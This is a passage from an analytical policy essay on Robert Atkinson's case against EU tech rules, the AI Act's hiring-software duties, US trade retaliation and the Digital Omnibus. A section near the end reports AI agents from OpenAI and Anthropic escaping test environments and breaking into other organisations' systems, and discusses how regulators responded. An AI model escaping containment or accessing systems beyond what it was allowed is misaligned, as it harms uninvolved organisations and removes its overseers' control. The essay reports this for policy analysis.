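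He sees the same motive behind "digital sovereignty", the European aim of depending less on foreign technology. In *Go to the Mattresses* he called the push for it "protectionist, pure and simple" and compared it to a demand for steel sovereignty, which he said would mean no steel imports. But a government can want a domestic supplier without banning foreign ones. Atkinson defends American subsidies for semiconductor factories for a similar reason, arguing that they are the only way to ensure domestic production in a critical industry.

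His best example is SecNumCloud, a French security certificate for cloud services that requires providers to keep data in the EU and limits foreign ownership. He says these conditions effectively shut foreign companies out of work for government agencies and more than 600 firms that run vital or essential services. Because foreign ownership is itself a criterion, nobody has to infer discrimination from which companies pay the most. France could still defend the rule on security grounds, since American law may apply to data held by an American company, but it would have to explain why a narrower safeguard would not be enough.

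### Retaliation

Atkinson's testimony and *Go to the Mattresses* contain a long menu of responses. He did not want Washington to use them all at once. The main ones are:

- An investigation of the DMA, and possibly other digital-sovereignty measures, under Section 301. This part of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate and retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices, traditionally with tariffs. He would also use it to restrict European services, including airlines and accounting firms.
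- Mirror taxes on large companies from countries with digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of big online businesses. A 1934 provision already lets the president tax foreign companies in response to discriminatory taxes, but no president has used it.
- Limits on sending Americans' personal data to European companies in Europe, if the two sides cannot agree on a simple way for data to flow.
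- Less access to federal contracts for European companies. He cites an official American estimate that in 2015 EU governments awarded American firms $300 million in contracts, while European firms won $2.8 billion in the United States.
- A right for American companies to sue European ones that use the DMA to obtain their confidential search data.

The report with Aka added a timetable under which a country that failed to change course within a quarter would move towards the next level of punishment. Washington would also offer countries with open digital markets closer cooperation on AI and reduce cooperation with others.

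Some of these measures could harm companies they are not aimed at. The right to sue could punish a small European search engine for using data that European law entitles it to receive. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist Feng interviewed, warned that American tariffs could fall on European exporters with little connection to technology. Atkinson would also restrict data flows purely as leverage, even though he told Congress that countries can protect privacy without doing so.

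In 2021 he said that each side could keep its own rules, provided that they were not "de facto trade barriers". That condition reconciles the statement with his later demand for punishment, which otherwise seems to conflict with it. He did not simply change his mind, because the 2021 paper already threatened tariffs or matching taxes in response to digital services taxes and proposed sharing less intelligence if Europe blocked data flows. In 2024 he told Congress that trade rules clash with domestic laws only when those laws discriminate and are an "unnecessary and disproportionate barrier to trade".

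On that principle, Europe may regulate as strictly as it likes if it does not discriminate. Most of the AI Act and the GDPR would be safe from retaliation, since they bind European companies too. France's cloud rules would be a reasonable target. Whether the DMA would be one too depends on disputed evidence about its purpose.

Atkinson does not always keep to this principle. In 2021 he wanted American regulators to press for changes to the AI Act partly because it would hurt innovation, which is a complaint about the quality of the law. He and Aka also rely heavily on the argument that American companies bear most of the costs. If that were enough to prove discrimination, Europe could hardly regulate any market that Americans lead, and would have little real freedom to keep its own rules.

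### What Washington has done

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American technology companies. A US–EU trade statement that August committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed in the statement that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would have made companies such as Netflix pay European internet providers for carrying their traffic. Atkinson had opposed these fees. The statement left the DMA in place. The European Parliament approved the trade deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the future of the DMA and of the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on platforms, remained unsettled.

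On 21 July, Foo (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that 25 members of Congress had asked the president to act. They wanted a Section 301 investigation of both laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. The Commission fined Google two days later. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the decision created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

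On 24 July Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Section 301 covers "unjustifiable" and "unreasonable" practices as well as "discriminatory" ones, so Washington could retaliate without proving the bias that Atkinson alleges. Atkinson had asked for an investigation of the DMA almost two years earlier, but there is no evidence that the administration was following his advice.

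Trump has also used tariff threats against digital services taxes. In June 2026 he threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its 3 percent tax. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported that he later made the same threat against imports from EU countries planning new taxes. Atkinson and Aka had argued that predictable consequences would deter such measures. Trump's threats have been less predictable than the timetable they proposed, and have not ended the dispute. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico, reported that EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax in late November.

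The federal government has also tried to limit AI regulation by American states. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge such laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. Atkinson's privacy bill would also override state laws, but it would replace them with national rights for consumers, which only Congress can create.

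## How supporters of risk-based regulation answer him

Supporters of risk-based regulation can defend a narrower idea than the precautionary principle as Atkinson defines it. They can argue that a company should check its AI before selling it if the AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and that the law should leave most other AI alone.

### How precautionary is the AI Act?

Supporters can point to the Act's text for a good answer on scope. The Act places almost no new duties on most AI, and even a tool built for a use it lists as high-risk can fall outside that class if it has no real influence on the decision. In the European Commission's examples from recruitment, software that ranks applicants is high-risk, while software that schedules interviews or confirms that a lawyer belongs to the bar is not. A provider that relies on this exception has to record its reasons and register the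 tool, and the exception never covers a tool that profiles people.

The high-risk requirements also accept some danger. In the current text, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable". Under Article 7, before adding to the list of high-risk uses, the Commission must consider harm that has already happened, whether people can opt out, and whether the outcome is reversible. It must also consider how large the benefits are, which would carry no weight under precaution in Atkinson's sense.

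None of this answers his objection to assessment before sale. Exempting companies that recommend films from assessment does not help a company that makes only hiring software. If the assessment delays its product or deters it from building one, the loss is the same however few other companies face the rule.

Atkinson's colleague Patrick Grady criticized the scope of the draft law in a 2023 report. In its press release for the report, *AI Act Should Be Tech Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), ITIF complained that the draft covered kinds of AI that had been in use for 30 years. Grady wanted the law to cover only AI with risks that other technology does not pose, which he identified as machine learning that nobody can interpret.

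That test would let some harmful tools through. Hiring software might learn from past decisions to deduct points for career breaks, which would rank many mothers lower even if anyone could read the rule. But Grady did find an oddity in the Act, because an employer who made the same deduction by hand would have no duties under it. The best reply is that software can repeat one mistake across thousands of applications and many employers. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, shares part of the concern about neutrality. It argues that some of the Act's provisions risk locking in particular technologies and business arrangements, even though lawmakers started from a neutral definition of an AI system.

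Atkinson's contrast between a precautionary Europe and an innovative America is much older than AI, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has tested it. In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Wiener and colleagues compared the strictness of European and American regulation from 1970 to 2004 for 100 risks sampled from a list of nearly 3,000. They found little overall difference, with a small shift towards greater European strictness. Europe was more precautionary about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was more precautionary about smoking, fine-particle air pollution and mad cow disease in donated blood. American law also keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective.

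Wiener's data end before the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act, and Congress has passed no equivalent of any of them, so Atkinson can fairly say that Europe and the United States have since diverged on digital technology. But he can't easily explain the divergence by a general European attachment to precaution, because Americans also accept requirements for proof before sale when they think a mistake would be serious enough. He still has to show that the harm from biased hiring software is not serious enough, or that some other remedy works better.

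### A small firm that ranks job applicants

A firm with 20 employees might have only one product, which reads CVs and gives recruiters a ranked list. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications". Leaving the final decision to a recruiter would not be enough to avoid the label, because the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

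From December 2027, the firm will have to do the following before it sells the product:

1. Identify how the tool could harm applicants, including through foreseeable misuse, and test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
2. Check that the training data represent the people the tool will rank, then look for bias and correct it. The firm may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if it can't find the bias any other way.
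3. Build in automatic logs, and give recruiters the means to understand, overrule or stop the tool.
4. Write technical documentation and instructions that state how accurate the tool is, and set up a quality management system in proportion to the firm's size.
5. Complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, and register it.

Under Article 43, a provider of hiring software carries out the conformity assessment itself and does not have to wait for an outside body. After the sale, the provider must monitor the tool, correct or withdraw it if it does not comply with the rules, and keep the documentation for ten years. The employer must put a competent person in charge of the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell job applicants that it is using the software.

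Atkinson's 2021 paper offers no alternative for this firm, but one can infer from his innovation principle that he would let it sell the tool at once and rely on existing discrimination law.

Existing law against discrimination at work is fairly strong on paper. EU law forbids employers to discriminate on grounds including sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. It also forbids practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage without good reason. Once a rejected applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

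Those facts are hard to get. Suppose the tool shortlists 10 percent of men and 7 percent of equally qualified women, and 10,000 women apply. At the men's rate, 1,000 women would get an interview, but only 700 do. None of the other 300 can see the pattern, because each knows only about her own rejection. The firm could find it with a single test. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, a rejected engineer, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a refusal to tell her anything could count as evidence.

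People can still sue the makers of such tools. Derek Mobley sued the American software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its system rejected him more than 100 times. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let an age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other older applicants as well. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and more than two years after Mobley sued, the court had not yet considered that question.

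The two approaches differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. The AI Act adds to discrimination law, so the comparison is between having both and having discrimination law alone.

| | AI Act and discrimination law | Discrimination law alone |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is fair | The firm pays for checks it did not need, and employers may get the tool late or never | The firm sells at once and pays little |
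| The tool is biased and a check would find it | The firm pays to correct it before anyone applies | Applicants lose interviews until someone proves the pattern, and the employer may then pay damages |
| The tool is biased and a check would miss it | Applicants lose interviews and the firm has paid for the check, but regulators can demand its records | Applicants lose interviews, and there may be no records to examine |

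Much depends on how often the check would find a real bias, which nobody knows yet because no firm has had to carry one out under the Act. A small firm assessing its only product has a strong incentive to pass it, and some assessments will probably be little more than paperwork. Even then, a regulator who later suspects discrimination can ask for the test results and the logs, so the ex ante duties make ex post enforcement easier.

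A compromise would let the firm sell first but require it to test for bias and keep records. That would preserve most of the evidence, but job applicants would bear the risk until the testing was done. For hiring software, this would differ little from the Act, which requires no outside approval and delays sale only by the time the firm needs to complete its own assessment. Atkinson's case against assessment before sale is stronger for products that need an outside examiner.

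### Do rules make people trust and use AI?

Article 1 of the AI Act lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among the law's aims. The theory is that people will use AI more if they know rules protect them, which would offset some of the cost of regulation.

Alan McQuinn and Daniel Castro disputed the same theory as applied to privacy law in ITIF's *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use* (2018). They compared regulation to safety standards for bicycle helmets. A helmet that survives a two-metre fall reassures cyclists, but requiring it to survive a three-metre fall would raise its price and barely reassure them more. They argued that basic privacy rules may likewise help people trust online services, but stricter rules mainly leave companies with less money to improve those services.

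McQuinn and Castro found no greater trust in countries with strict privacy laws than in countries with moderate or limited ones. They also found that internet access, social media use and online shopping grew more in the United States than in the EU after an earlier European privacy law. This is weak evidence about cause, because worried populations may demand strict laws, and many things besides privacy law affect how quickly people take up online shopping. McQuinn and Castro conceded that they lacked the data to settle how regulation affects trust. McQuinn was less cautious in ITIF's press release, where he said the evidence showed that additional regulation does not increase trust. The report also placed the EU in the early stages of "Regulatory Hell" less than two months after the GDPR took effect, too soon for anyone to have measured its effects.

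Supporters of regulation have little better evidence on adoption than Atkinson does. In *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) reported that citizens surveyed in six countries did not favour deregulation or want AI innovation to go unchecked. Citizens' views matter when a democracy decides how much growth to trade for protection, and Helberger's team complained that the Commission's plan for European AI mentioned innovation 62 times in 25 pages and citizens only six times. But the survey does not show that rules increase use, because people can want strict rules for a product they already use every day, or avoid a well-regulated one.

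In *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, some companies also said that a single European framework strengthens public trust and gives competitors a level playing field. The study drew on 15 interviews and a workshop, so it shows that some businesses see advantages in the law but not how many do. It also found significant hurdles in putting the Act into practice.

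In late 2025, as Brussels prepared to loosen its rules, Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, called it "magical thinking" to expect deregulation to produce a European AI industry. Writing on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, he blamed Europe's lag on obstacles other than regulation, as Bradford does. He added that deregulation would reduce the kind of innovation he values, in which companies compete to make safe products that protect privacy.

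Solove is probably right that loosening the rules would not give Europe its own Google. Looser rules could still help somewhat, as the fall in venture deals after the GDPR suggests, and Solove offers no measurements to show otherwise. His point about the direction of innovation is harder for Atkinson to answer, because counts of start-ups or investments do not distinguish careful products from careless ones.

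McQuinn and Castro ended with a test that is more useful than their curve. They wrote that a rule should target a specific and substantial harm, limit that harm directly, and bring benefits greater than its costs. A duty to check hiring software for bias meets the first two conditions. Whether its benefits exceed its costs is still unsettled, but an institute that accepts these conditions can't reject the duty merely because it applies before sale.

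### Models that escaped their tests

The hiring example involves a familiar harm that existing law already forbids. General-purpose models could cause damage on a much larger scale, and the first serious dispute over the Act's rules for them concerns two American companies.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question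 was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test, a question Euronews raised in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this puts both incidents outside the Act. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but applying that phrase to an unplanned escape is a stretch. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that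 the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion would also be harder to invoke for any model already on sale.

The incidents support imposing some duties before harm occurs. The organisations the agents attacked were not customers and had not agreed to any risk. A court can order compensation for a break-in, but compensation would be a poor remedy if a more capable model disabled a hospital or a power grid. Even Atkinson's innovation principle allows protections where harms make them necessary, and here the harm has already happened. He wrote his 2021 paper before agents of this kind existed.

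They are weaker evidence for the AI Act as it stands. Its duties for the most advanced models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. If the lawyers are right about the exclusion, the Act also focuses on the wrong stage, because these models did damage before anyone sold them. A rule requiring secure containment during testing would address the danger more directly than documents due when a model goes on sale. It would still be an ex ante rule and would reach further into companies' research than the rules Atkinson already opposes.

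### The Digital Omnibus

While the Commission was preparing to enforce one part of the Act, the EU was postponing another through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council, which represents national governments, did so on 29 June.

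The Omnibus mainly delayed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes several other changes. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act and will get AI requirements under its own safety law. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the rules for products such as toys or medical devices already contain similar AI requirements. The Omnibus also made parts of the law stricter by adding the ban on AI that generates sexual images of children or of people without their consent, and by shortening the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, the Omnibus did not repeal any duty already in force.

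The Council presented the changes as a response to Draghi's report and to a 2024 call by EU leaders for a "simplification revolution". European governments have thus accepted part of Atkinson's decade-long complaint about regulatory burdens, but not his remedy, since the Omnibus keeps the assessment before sale. The European Commission said the changes would make the Act easier for businesses to follow while maintaining its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. Philip Haynes, a public policy scholar writing for the research project behind ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, linked the changes to a growing debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

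Critics disagree about whether the EU gave up too much or too little. Helberger's team had warned in July 2025 that "simplification" might mean deregulation. But Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that the EU had only gained time.

The example of the small firm with the hiring software supports Raposo's argument. The firm gets 16 more months to comply, but then faces almost the same requirements as before. Firms of its size could already use the simplified documentation form, which the Omnibus mainly extended to somewhat larger ones. Job applicants must wait until December 2027 for protections that were due in August 2026.

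The best reason for the delay is to allow time to finish the overdue technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. If the rest are late again, the firm will face all its duties in December 2027 with few official methods for meeting them.
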